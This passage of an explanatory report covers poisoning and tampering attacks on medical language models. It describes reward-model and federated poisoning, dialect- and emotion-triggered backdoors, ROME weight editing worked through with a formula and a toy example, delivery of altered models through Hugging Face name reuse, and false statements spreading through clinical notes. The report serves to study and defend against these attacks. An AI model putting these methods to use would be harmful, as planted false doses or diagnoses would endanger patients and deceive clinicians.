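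The attack worked partly because developers often fine-tune the main model on the preferred replies from the same comparisons they use to train the reward model. The planted replies therefore entered the main model's training too, so it already mentioned the chosen name sometimes, and the reward model could reinforce those mentions. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the attack was less effective when the two models were trained on separate data.

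*RLHFPoison* (2023) examined a weaker attacker, an ordinary reviewer who can only rank replies. Reversing selected rankings made a model write longer replies. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also describes attacks with a trigger, in which the reward model scores bad replies highly only when a certain phrase appears, and the main model then learns the same association.

None of these experiments tested prescribing. The closest result concerns favourable or unfavourable mentions of Pfizer, which is very different from choosing a drug for a patient. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that adapts a decision-support model with 1,000 to 5,000 examples of feedback. An insider adds 100 to 200 biased examples, and the model begins to recommend particular drugs when certain cues appear in a patient's history. The insider's share would be between 2% and 20%, which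 is similar to or higher than the shares in *Best-of-Venom*, but there would be at most a tenth as many poisoned examples. We don't know whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more here.

Such a bias would probably be easiest to plant where several drugs are acceptable, such as different brands of statin. The reviewer's choices would look like ordinary clinical judgement, and no single recommendation would be wrong. Feedback that favours 8 grams of paracetamol over 4 would be much easier to spot. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurement, that detecting their hypothetical attack would take 6 to 12 months.

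### One dishonest hospital among several

Federated learning gives a participating hospital more direct influence, because the hospital itself calculates how the weights should change. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The central server sends the current weights to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
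4. The server averages the updates, usually counting hospitals with more patients more heavily, and adds the result to the model.

A dishonest hospital can train on records with false labels. It can also skip the training and send updates designed to push the model in a chosen direction. Plain averaging of the hospitals' updates puts no limit on how far one hospital can push the model.

The usual defence is a rule that reduces the influence of outliers. A simple one takes the median, or middle value, of the updates instead of their average. Suppose a server gives five hospitals equal influence. Four honest hospitals each send an update for a single weight, and the fifth sends −9.2.

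| Honest updates | Fifth hospital | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | absent | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | −9.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| −1.0, 0.2, 1.9, 3.1 | absent | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| −1.0, 0.2, 1.9, 3.1 | −9.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

The attack reverses the average in both cases. The median hardly moves when the honest hospitals agree, but it drops from 1.05 to 0.2 when they differ, as hospitals with different patients often do. Another common rule, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. It gives 1.0 in the first case and about 0.37 in the second.

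The attacker also gains nothing from such an extreme number if the server uses the median. In the first group of hospitals, an update of 0.8 would produce the same median of 1.0 and look normal. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it for many weights over many rounds.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) shows that outlier-resistant rules have further problems when only a few hospitals take part. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may send arbitrary or malicious updates.) Researchers usually test these rules with 20 to 100 simulated participants of similar size, but real medical collaborations typically have three to six hospitals. Krum, which selects the single update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five participants to withstand one attacker. None of the outlier-resistant rules in the study is valid when two of four hospitals are attackers.

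If one centre holds more than half the data, a median weighted by the amount of data always equals that centre's update, whether it is honest or not. In one of Malkani's datasets, one of the six centres held 53.4% of the skin images. When that centre attacked, rules that weighted centres by their amount of data lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy to the attack. Rules that counted every centre equally lost 2 to 4 points to the attack, plus 7.5 to 10.4 points because the centre's honest data was missing.

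Counting hospitals equally also has a drawback, even without an attack. An honest hospital with unusual patients may send updates that look like outliers, and the rule will discount them. In a heart disease dataset, this mostly affected a Swiss hospital with 6% of the patients. In two other datasets, it tended to affect larger institutions.

Malkani used small prediction models, not language models, so the percentages don't carry over to a medical chatbot. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Akan, 2026) proposes a defence that compares the relationships among several participants' updates to a federated language model. The defence improved accuracy by 1.21% over existing ones, but the tests used news articles and general questions, not medical text.

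Abtahi and colleagues consider existing outlier-resistant rules inadequate against sophisticated attackers but still recommend them as the main defence for federated learning. In their hypothetical example, one of 20 to 50 institutions makes a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers, and privacy rules would make it hard to identify that institution.

### Harm to one group of patients

Poisoning can also affect some patients much more than others. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tested this with dialect in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned small general models on ordinary instructions plus a few prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with replies reflecting racist stereotypes. They then asked the models questions in both that dialect and standard American English, and used a classifier to score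 the replies for toxicity.

With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 ordinary ones, a Llama model with 3 billion weights went from a score of 5.3 to 35.1 on prompts in the dialect, but only from 0.8 to 4.5 on the standard English versions. The results were erratic, however. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 ordinary ones, the same model scored only 2.4 on the dialect prompts, lower than before the attack, while a model with 1 billion weights scored 66.1. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but these figures don't consistently support that.

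Replies can also be harmful without containing offensive words. In some tests with low toxicity scores, GPT-4o was used as a judge and found racial stereotypes in the replies. In medicine, a comparable attack might produce polite replies that downplay a patient's pain, which a toxicity filter would miss. This is an inference, since the experiment included no medical advice.

Overall accuracy can hide harm to a small group, just as it can hide a single false dose. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for 5% of patients and stays the same for everyone else, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical insider who poisons an image-analysis model so that it misses pneumonia in one demographic group, and they note that the errors could look like an existing health disparity. The same confusion could arise with a text model. Comparing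 results by patient group would reveal the gap, but it wouldn't show whether someone had caused it deliberately.

### Writing style as a trigger

A trigger with no fixed wording can be a dialect or an emotional tone. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a small share of ordinary instructions in a particular emotional style without changing their meaning, and paired the rewritten instructions with a reply of the attacker's choice. The wording varied, so the emotional style was the main thing the examples had in common.

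When 364 poisoned examples made up 1% of the fine-tuning set for general instructions, the attack success rate was above 99% on all four main models, which had about 7 billion weights each. In a separate task, sorting news articles by topic, 0.5% poison was enough for a rate of at least 99.9% on seven models. Performance on ordinary input barely changed in most cases.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the models were responding to superficial features rather than emotional tone. Adding capital letters to neutral instructions set off the backdoor in 3.4% of cases, adding repeated punctuation did so in 5.8%, and adding emoji did so in 31%. Adding all three set it off in 45.3%. The full emotional rewrite set it off in 98.4% of cases, and in 93.1% after the researchers removed the emoji and normalised the capitals and punctuation. When they rewrote the emotional instructions in a neutral tone,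 the rate fell to zero.

A filter that removes unusual words had almost no effect, because no single word triggers the backdoor. After four more passes of training on clean examples, the backdoor still worked 94.1% of the time on one model and 90.4% on another. On the first model, the same clean training reduced the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence structure from 99.05% to 0.55%, so how long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on its trigger.

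These experiments used general tasks, and the attacker's reply was always the same sentence or category. Harmful medical advice would have to suit each patient to be convincing, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Training a model to give such advice may take more examples. But if such an attack worked, some patients would set off the backdoor themselves, because people who are frightened or in pain often write emotionally.

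## Can a finished model's weights be altered unnoticed?

Weight editing replaces a chosen fact in a model directly, whereas data poisoning works only if the model learns what the attacker wants during training. Weight editing comes from research into where language models store facts and how developers could correct outdated ones.

### How a model stores a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that carries information about it. The layer's attention module copies information between tokens, and its feed-forward module transforms each token's vector separately.

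Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They gave it the start of a sentence, such as one about the location of the Space Needle (Seattle), and recorded every vector inside the model. Then they added random noise to the subject's name, which reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one vector from the clean run. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Most of this effect came from feed-forward modules in the middle layers.

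Meng and colleagues concluded that these modules work like a lookup table. The first half of each module turns the subject into a vector called the key. The second half multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, to produce a second vector, called the value, which holds what the model has learned about the subject. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. For paracetamol, the key would represent the drug's name and the value would include the 4-gram limit.

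### How a rank-one edit replaces the value

To plant the 8-gram limit, an attacker needs an edited matrix, Ŵ, that returns a new value for paracetamol and changes the output for other keys as little as possible. Meng and colleagues derived an exact solution, which they call Rank-One Model Editing (ROME):

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ is the edited one.
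- k is the subject's key, averaged over short texts that end with its name.
- v is the new value, a vector chosen to make the model state the false fact.
- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of many other pieces of text. The researchers estimated C from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and also swaps a matrix's rows and columns.
- Λ is a column of numbers, the gap between the new value v and the old value Wk, divided by a single number.

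The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row, so each of the matrix's rows is a multiple of that row.

In a toy example with two numbers per vector, the later layers write "4 grams" when W outputs (1, 0) and "8 grams" when it outputs (0, 1). Paracetamol has the key (1, 0). A second drug, which also has a 4-gram limit, has the key (1, 1). If W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), both keys produce the output (1, 0).

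With these two keys as the columns of K, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹k is (1, −1). The divisor in Λ is then 1, so Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding the change to W gives the edited matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (1, −1).

| Drug | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Second drug | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Third drug, left out of K | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

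All four weights have changed, but the second drug's output is exactly the same as before. The third drug was not in K, and its output has moved halfway towards "8 grams". A real model's keys contain thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to keep facts apart. But the model also stores far more facts than a key has numbers, so an edit will probably affect some of them by accident.

### False medical facts in four models

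In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues used the ROME formula to plant false biomedical facts in four open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron, a medical version of Llama-2. Their test set paired each of 1,025 facts with a false replacement. For example, it paired the fact that insulin treats high blood sugar with the false statement that it treats low blood sugar. They wrote the test prompts with help from GPT-4o. A doctor inspected 50 entries and judged 47 fully consistent with the intended false statement.

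After the edits, the probability of the false answer rose greatly and that of the correct answer fell. The same happened when the researchers paraphrased the question, so the models had not just memorised one sentence. The false facts also appeared in free text. After an edit that presented nitroprusside, a blood pressure drug, as a treatment for high blood sugar, GPT-J repeated the claim in several contexts. The models' perplexity on ordinary text did not change, so a general check of language quality would not have exposed the edits.

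Han and colleagues report that they changed 1.1% of the weights. The percentage reflects the size of the matrix they edited, not how subtle the edit was. In GPT-J, that matrix has 16,384 × 4,096 weights, or about 67 million out of 6 billion.

The researchers also wrote a false statement related to each of 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam and edited Llama-3 8B to insert these statements. The edited model gave a different answer from the original on 36.0% of the questions. The original model may have answered some questions wrongly, and a changed answer can be right, so this figure is not an error rate. Nearly two thirds of the answers stayed the same, perhaps because exam questions often describe a patient and require several steps of reasoning, so one false fact may not decide the answer.

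For comparison, Han and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer on the same false statements, as a stand-in for data poisoning. The rank-one edit did better on all four of their measures: how often the model gave the false answer, how well that answer survived paraphrasing, how far it carried over to related questions, and how well unrelated answers stayed the same. Fine-tuning one layer on one statement is a weak form of poisoning, so the result doesn't show that editing is more effective than the large-scale fine-tuning on patient notes by Yang and colleagues. Han and colleagues also found that rank-one editing made a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

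An earlier medical test produced less convincing text. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) used ROME to alter the advice that BioGPT, a biomedical model, gave on breast cancer care. One edit was meant to make the model name the drug mesna instead of Tylenol (paracetamol) as a treatment for pain. The edited models' answers were less coherent than those of models fine-tuned on poisoned examples, and a careful reader might notice the incoherence.

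### How many edits a model tolerates

In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used general facts but tested side effects more thoroughly than earlier experiments had. They planted false facts in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and ROME succeeded in 87% to 99% of cases. After five edits, Llama-3 8B scored within about a percentage point of its original results on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. However, the three models kept their original answers only 41% to 50% of the time on questions that the edit should not have affected. A hospital that relied on standard benchmarks would miss this damage, but questions about closely related facts might reveal it.

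The false facts also had little effect on answers that depended on several facts in sequence. Models edited with ROME reached the conclusion that followed from the false fact in 18% to 24% of cases, compared with 16% to 22% before editing. An edited medical model might therefore state an 8-gram limit for paracetamol when asked directly but still write a treatment plan based on 4 grams. Mao and colleagues also found that specialised facts were harder to replace than common knowledge, although they tested only 100 specialised facts.

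An attacker who wants to change many facts risks destroying the model. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied edits one after another to several models. With most methods, including ROME, the models' scores soon fell to nearly zero. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, lost an average of 2.7 points of accuracy after ten ROME edits. After 100, it solved almost none of the mathematical test problems.

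Ren and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how much a model's internal signals vary. If signals typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 0.01 in another, an edit that shifts both by 0.1 is 1% of the usual variation in the first direction and ten times the usual variation in the second. Large language models have many directions with little variation, and the distortion accumulates with each edit. They present this as a hypothesis, but larger distortions tended to go with worse performance for several editing methods.

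One newer method, AlphaEdit, avoids much of the damage by confining edits to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. The reasoning model kept nearly all its accuracy after 100 AlphaEdit changes. After a long series of AlphaEdit changes, Llama-3.1 8B gave the new answer 69% of the time but applied the new facts correctly in related questions only 9% of the time. An attacker could therefore insert many false facts without ruining the model, though many of the edits would work poorly.

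These results are lower than those of Han and colleagues partly because the scoring was stricter. Han and colleagues counted how many tokens matched the false statement, which gives partial credit. Ren and colleagues had the model write a complete answer and used another model to score its meaning.

### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

A hospital or supplier often fine-tunes a downloaded model before using it. Han and colleagues warn that planted facts could carry over to every model derived from the edited one. However, they tested only whether the facts persisted within a conversation, where a change to the weights would last anyway.

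Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited general models, fine-tuned them on unrelated questions, and measured how many edits still worked. They used AlphaEdit, MEMIT (which spreads many edits over several layers) and a third method, but not ROME. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the success rate, in percent, for 100 edits on one of their two sets of facts.

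| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |
| GPT-J 6B, MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-J 6B, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |

Full fine-tuning removed most of the edits from Llama-2 but almost none from GPT-J, so a hospital can't assume that its own fine-tuning has removed any edits from a model. Fine-tuning only the edited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer, but the hospital would have to know which layers had been edited.

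Fine-tuning can erase a false fact without restoring the true one. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the original model gave Paris as a person's place of work, the edit changed this to Philadelphia, and the fine-tuned model answered London. Similarly, a model with an edited paracetamol limit could, after fine-tuning, give a figure that is neither the true 4 grams nor the false 8. Edits involving common words tended to survive fine-tuning better than those involving rare words.

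ROME edits also fade when a model is fine-tuned. Wen and Zhang (2025) tested 50 edited facts in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* and found that fine-tuning erased them more easily than facts learned in pre-training. On GPT-2 XL, ROME and MEMIT edits faded the most in three of four types of fine-tuning. The exception was training on short factual statements in the same format as the edits, where ROME edits survived best. None of these experiments used medical facts or medical fine-tuning data. If a hospital's own fine-tuning data included correct statements about the drug, they would probably weaken the edit further.

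### Whether newer models resist editing

Reasoning models are harder to edit with current methods. When Ren and colleagues made a single ROME edit to an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, the model gave the false answer in 36% of cases. The edit could make the model begin with the new fact, but its written reasoning often led back to the old one. Cheng and colleagues left a DeepSeek model out of their study because editing worked poorly on it. *CRANE* (2026) describes a similar problem in reasoning models that handle both images and text. These models reason about the contradiction between old and new facts, and deeper changes to the weights can destroy the format of their reasoning.

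Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts structure, in which each layer contains many separate feed-forward modules, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *MoEEdit* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that uses 8 of 128 experts for each token. An attacker applying the older methods directly would have to edit all 128. If the attacker edits only some, the altered output can cause routers in later layers to choose different experts. But methods designed for these models are already reducing this obstacle. *MoEEdit* proposes one, and *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) tests another on models with 20 to 35 billion weights, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B.

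*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that model editing relies on shortcuts that force the desired output without capturing what the new fact means. This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants to correct a model, but it matters less to an attacker, who may need only a wrong answer to a common question.

A model that resists rank-one edits can still be tampered with. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune them on false answers, as Yang and colleagues did with models of up to 70 billion weights. This takes more computing and more examples, but the attacker can keep adjusting the model until the result looks right.

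### How an altered model reaches a hospital

The best-known demonstration predates both medical experiments and used a general model. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J to spread misinformation on one topic while performing normally on others, then publishing it on Hugging Face. The altered model gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, their company, Mithril Security, uploaded it as "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made the original. The page included a warning, which a real attacker would leave out, that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false information.

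A replacement model can have exactly the same name as the original. Software usually downloads a model from Hugging Face using the author's name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, found that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the name again. The new owner can then upload a different model at the old address, and software that still uses that address will download the replacement. If the author has only moved to a new name, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, but the redirect stops once someone else takes the old name and uploads a model there, according to SC Media.

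This route can also pass through companies that a hospital trusts. SC Media reports that Unit 42 found models from deleted accounts in the catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The researchers re-registered some of the abandoned names and showed that they could deliver malicious code. They did not plant false facts, but altered weights could be delivered the same way and would be harder to notice, because they run no suspicious program. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* describes a real attack through Hugging Face in which malware stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. That attack did not alter medical facts either.

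Han and colleagues describe a more ordinary route, in which one group downloads a model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result for others to build on. An attacker can upload a useful medical model with a false fact inside it. Groups that build on it may test whether it does their task well without checking where each earlier version came from.

An attacker could also change a model's behavior through an adapter, a small add-on weight file produced by LoRA. Cheng and colleagues note that model-sharing sites and cloud providers distribute or support such files. An adapter adds to a weight matrix the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. A rank-one edit has the same form, with a single column and a single row, so an adapter could in principle carry one. The hospital could then verify that its main model is identical to the developer's original and still get the false dose from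 the adapter. Nobody appears to have tested this with a medical fact.

When a hospital buys a documentation or decision-support product, the supplier may choose the model, the adapters and the updates. If the supplier downloads an altered copy, every customer receives it. The hospital may not know which model the product contains. If so, it can't check whether anyone has reported a problem with the model.

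### Open-weight models and company services

Das and colleagues point out that model editing requires access to the weights. An outsider can't edit a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Mao and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but only by placing false facts in the text the models received, which leaves the weights unchanged. Their high success rates therefore don't show that anyone can alter these models' weights. A customer who fine-tunes a model through the company's service changes only that customer's version.

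An attacker would have to break into the company or work there to edit the main model, which is much harder than publishing a copy under a similar name. But the change would reach every customer at once, and hospitals can't inspect the weights. The company can also update the model at any time, so a hospital that notices different answers can't easily tell whether an update or tampering caused the change.

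A hospital can keep one version of an open-weight model for years and compare its file with the developer's original, which is easier if the developer signs the weights. This check protects the hospital only if the original is sound. Han and colleagues' models had fewer than 10 billion weights, a size that suits hospitals with modest hardware. An attacker can test an edit on the same public model that a hospital is likely to download. Poisoned pre-training data can affect both open-weight and private models, because companies that keep their weights private also train on text from the web.

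## How could poisoning put false statements into clinical notes?

If a supplier builds an AI scribe on an altered model, false information can end up in patients' records. While a chatbot's wrong answer affects the person who reads it, a false statement in a note can also mislead other clinicians and billing staff, and cause errors in the output of any model that later processes the note or trains on it.

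### The path of a note

Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, but the scribe's draft gives the limit as 8 grams. The table traces a note from the consultation to its use as training data. The errors in the table are hypothetical.

| Stage | How a false statement could enter | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The patient gives a false history | The doctor's questions, examination and tests |
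| AI draft | The scribe's model changes or adds a statement | A comparison with the recording |
| Clinician's review | The doctor adds a mistake while editing | The doctor's memory of the conversation |
| Record | Someone copies an error from an older note | A nurse, a pharmacist or the patient |
| Later care | Another model repeats the error in a summary | A clinician who checks the original note |
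| Billing | Software turns a false diagnosis into a billing code | An auditor with evidence other than the note |
| Training data | The hospital trains a model on the signed notes | The people who select and check the data |

The doctor who held the consultation has the best chance of catching the 8-gram error, because they know what they said. Anyone who reads the signed note later has only the text, unless the hospital keeps the recording. A billing audit may not catch the error either, because the bill and the note come from the same draft and will match.

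An AI scribe that nobody has tampered with can also put false statements in the record, because it will accurately write down a made-up history. And a poisoned model can draw a false conclusion from an accurate note. Researchers have tested several of the steps by which poisoning could put false statements into notes, but none of the experiments below used an AI scribe.

### A model trained on breast cancer notes

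Das and colleagues fine-tuned BioGPT on clinical notes, the kind of text that a documentation tool learns from. They collected 6.5 million notes on 26,692 Mayo Clinic patients diagnosed with breast cancer between 2013 and 2022. They selected notes on treatment and care planning, removed identifying details, and used 65,000 of them for fine-tuning.

The researchers put the false information in separate questions and answers and did not alter the clinical notes, although the abstract describes attacks "on de-identified breast cancer clinical notes". GPT-3.5 wrote fluent answers about breast cancer care that included a wrong drug or procedure, and the researchers used these to fine-tune both the public version of BioGPT and the version that had trained on the notes. They call the wrong terms "trigger words", but the attack has no trigger in the usual sense because these terms appear in the model's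 answers and not in users' questions.

The test had 44 questions about treatment at each stage of the disease and about side effects, which the researchers expanded to 1,936 question-and-answer pairs using synonyms. When asked which drug treats diarrhoea, the poisoned model that had trained on the notes named mesna instead of loperamide. It correctly explained that mesna binds toxic by-products of chemotherapy and protects the bladder, but falsely added that this reduces the risk of diarrhoea. An oncologist would probably notice the error, but the correct part of the explanation could persuade a reader who knows less about the drug.

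The poisoned answers were fluent, with an average perplexity of 22 on the version trained on notes, compared with 39 for the clean model. Das and colleagues conclude that standard measures would hardly distinguish the two, but in their own tests the overlap in wording with the reference answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73 on that version and from 0.85 to 0.69 on the public one. A hospital with its own reference answers might have noticed the drop. However, a score of 1.00 is odd for a model that writes free text, and the paper doesn't explain it.

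We can't tell how often the attack worked. The poisoned models used the planted terms far more often than the clean ones did, but the paper gives neither an attack success rate nor the number of poisoned examples. It calls its counts of these terms percentages, yet the chart's scale runs to 250. BioGPT is also an old model, with a design based on GPT-2 from 2019.

The team's other attack, the rank-one edit, produced the output most like a clinical note. The edited model's answer to a question about nausea listed mesna alongside a real anti-nausea drug and included when to repeat the dose. This looks like an instruction in a treatment plan, probably because the model had trained on thousands of such instructions.

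However, drafting a note differs from answering a question because a scribe receives the conversation as input. If the doctor said "loperamide", the correct drug is already in the text the model summarises, and a false association in its weights may not override it. The risk is probably greater where the scribe adds something nobody said, such as the reason for a prescription or standard advice to the patient.

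### Reports written from images

A false association in a model's weights has more influence on a radiology report than on a note drafted from a conversation, because the model has to produce the findings from the image instead of copying them from what was said.

*BadToken* (2025) describes a backdoor of this kind in a model that reads images and writes text. The researchers used 2,000 chest X-rays with diagnoses written by GPT-4. When the trigger appeared on an X-ray, the backdoored model added harmful suggestions to its diagnosis. It did this for 49 of 50 test images (98%), but with so few images, the true rate could be as low as about 89%.

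The backdoor also activated on one of the 50 images without the trigger. The trigger was a mark resembling one found on many real X-rays, and the researchers suggest that the model had trouble picking it out from the background. In a hospital, accidental activations could affect patients whom nobody had targeted, but they would also give staff more chances to notice the backdoor.

An attacker may not need any of the hospital's data to plant such a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes backdoors in image-to-text models that can be planted without access to the original training data. Its experiments used captions and questions about general images, so they apply to radiology only by analogy.

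False reports can also come from documents that a system looks up. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines an attack that leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead alters radiology reports in the collection from which a report-writing system retrieves examples. One altered report describes a mildly enlarged heart and slight opacities in the lungs, where the original described a normal chest X-ray. All but one of its sentences differ from the original, but every new abnormality is mild or slight.

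If a poisoned model described a large tumour on a clear X-ray, a radiologist would immediately reject the draft. But a busy reviewer may leave in a statement like the "mildly" enlarged heart in that example, because it is closer to a matter of judgement.

### What a clinician's review would have to catch

These experiments show that a poisoned model can write false medical text. They don't measure how much of it would reach a patient's record, because none of them had clinicians review the output as they would review a draft before signing it.

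*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* argues that users in general tend to judge AI-generated health text by its medical language instead of its content. A doctor reviewing a note knows more than most users and was present at the consultation, but fluent wording may still make an error easier to miss.

A doctor who said "4 grams" has a good chance of noticing "8 grams" in the note. A missing symptom is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong, and so is a routine phrase such as "heart sounds normal" when the doctor never listened to the heart.

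Even good review may not reveal an attack. Suppose 40 doctors at a hospital together sign 400 notes a year that mention the paracetamol limit, and a poisoned scribe writes 8 grams in 90% of them, or 360. If the doctors catch 80% of these errors, they correct 288 drafts and sign the other 72 uncorrected. Each doctor makes about seven of these corrections a year, few enough that the errors could look like ordinary software mistakes. The hospital would see the pattern only if it stored and compared the doctors' edits. These numbers are hypothetical, and the 80% catch rate in particular is a guess.

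### When other models read the notes

Once a false statement is in a signed note, other models may repeat it. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how well models recognise false medical claims in their input. They did not poison or edit any of the models.

Doctors inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. The researchers also used 140 false claims from online forums and 300 short clinical cases. They asked each model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim 46.1% of the time in discharge notes and 8.9% of the time in Reddit posts. He reports that the test covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers'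 institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

In Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, Omar suggests that style explains the gap, because models learn to associate clinical language with authority. The claims themselves may also explain part of the difference. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes separate sets of claims for the notes and the posts, although the article describes the test as presenting the same claim in two styles. One false note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which sounds harmless, whereas putting garlic in the rectum to support the immune system sounds absurd in any style.

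The clinical cases are another reason for doubt, because they were also medically realistic but the models seldom accepted their false claims. Perhaps one false line is easier to miss in a long discharge note, whatever its style.

Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted false claims more than 45% of the time on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% across all the material. The models Dennstädt names date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers may be using one that accepts false claims more often.

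The result matters for poisoning because a false statement can spread even after a hospital replaces the poisoned scribe with a sound one. The old notes still contain the 8-gram limit, and the new software may use them to draft summaries and referral letters. In the test, the researchers had asked the models to look for errors. A model asked only to summarise is probably less likely to detect them.

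A simple calculation shows when such an error would spread. Let m be the number of later notes that draw on each note, a the chance that the software repeats a false statement, and c the chance that a clinician removes it. Each false note then leads, on average, to

R = m × a × (1 − c)

new false notes. If R is above 1, the number of false notes grows with each round of copying. If it is below 1, the error dies out.

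Suppose five later notes draw on each note and the software repeats errors 46% of the time. If clinicians catch half of the errors, each note containing the error leads to an average of 1.15 more (R = 1.15), so the error spreads. If they catch 60%, R is 0.92 and the error gradually disappears. R falls below 1 when clinicians catch more than about 57%. If the software repeated errors only 10.6% of the time, R would be 0.53 even if clinicians caught none.

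The 46% figure is only a stand-in, because it measures how often models failed to flag a false claim, not how often they copied one. Dennstädt reports that the researchers regard human review as indispensable. In this calculation, a better model reduces copied errors as effectively as better review.

### A false prediction from an accurate note

The record can also be correct while the model that reads it is poisoned. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in four models that predict from a patient's notes whether the patient will die in hospital. These BERT-family models classify text and do not write notes, so the attack changes the prediction without changing the record.

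The researchers used notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III, with 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing. They inserted a trigger into some training notes and changed the recorded outcome. They also adjusted training so that some of the model's attention heads, which pick out relevant words, focused on the trigger.

When the trigger appeared in a note, the four models gave the attacker's chosen prediction in 88% to 91% of cases. On ordinary notes, they performed about as well as clean models, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. One model's AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.86, and the others' changed by no more than 0.01.

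In another test on one of the models, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time whether it changed predictions of death to survival or the reverse. The death-to-survival result is less convincing because we can't tell how much the trigger added. About 88% of the patients in the test set survived, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right about 88% of the time. The model meant to change predictions of death to survival was right 89.5% of the time on ordinary notes. If that figure covers the whole test set, the model could have missed up to 91% of the deaths without any trigger.

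The evidence for the reverse attack is much stronger. That model was right on 89.1% of ordinary notes, so it wrongly predicted death for at most 12% of the survivors. With the trigger, it predicted death in 90.3% of cases.

Lyu and colleagues warn that a false prediction of survival could delay urgent treatment. It could also become a false statement in the record if a doctor relies on it and writes "low risk" in a note, or if software copies the score into a summary. The experiment did not test either possibility.

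### Paid patients with scripted histories

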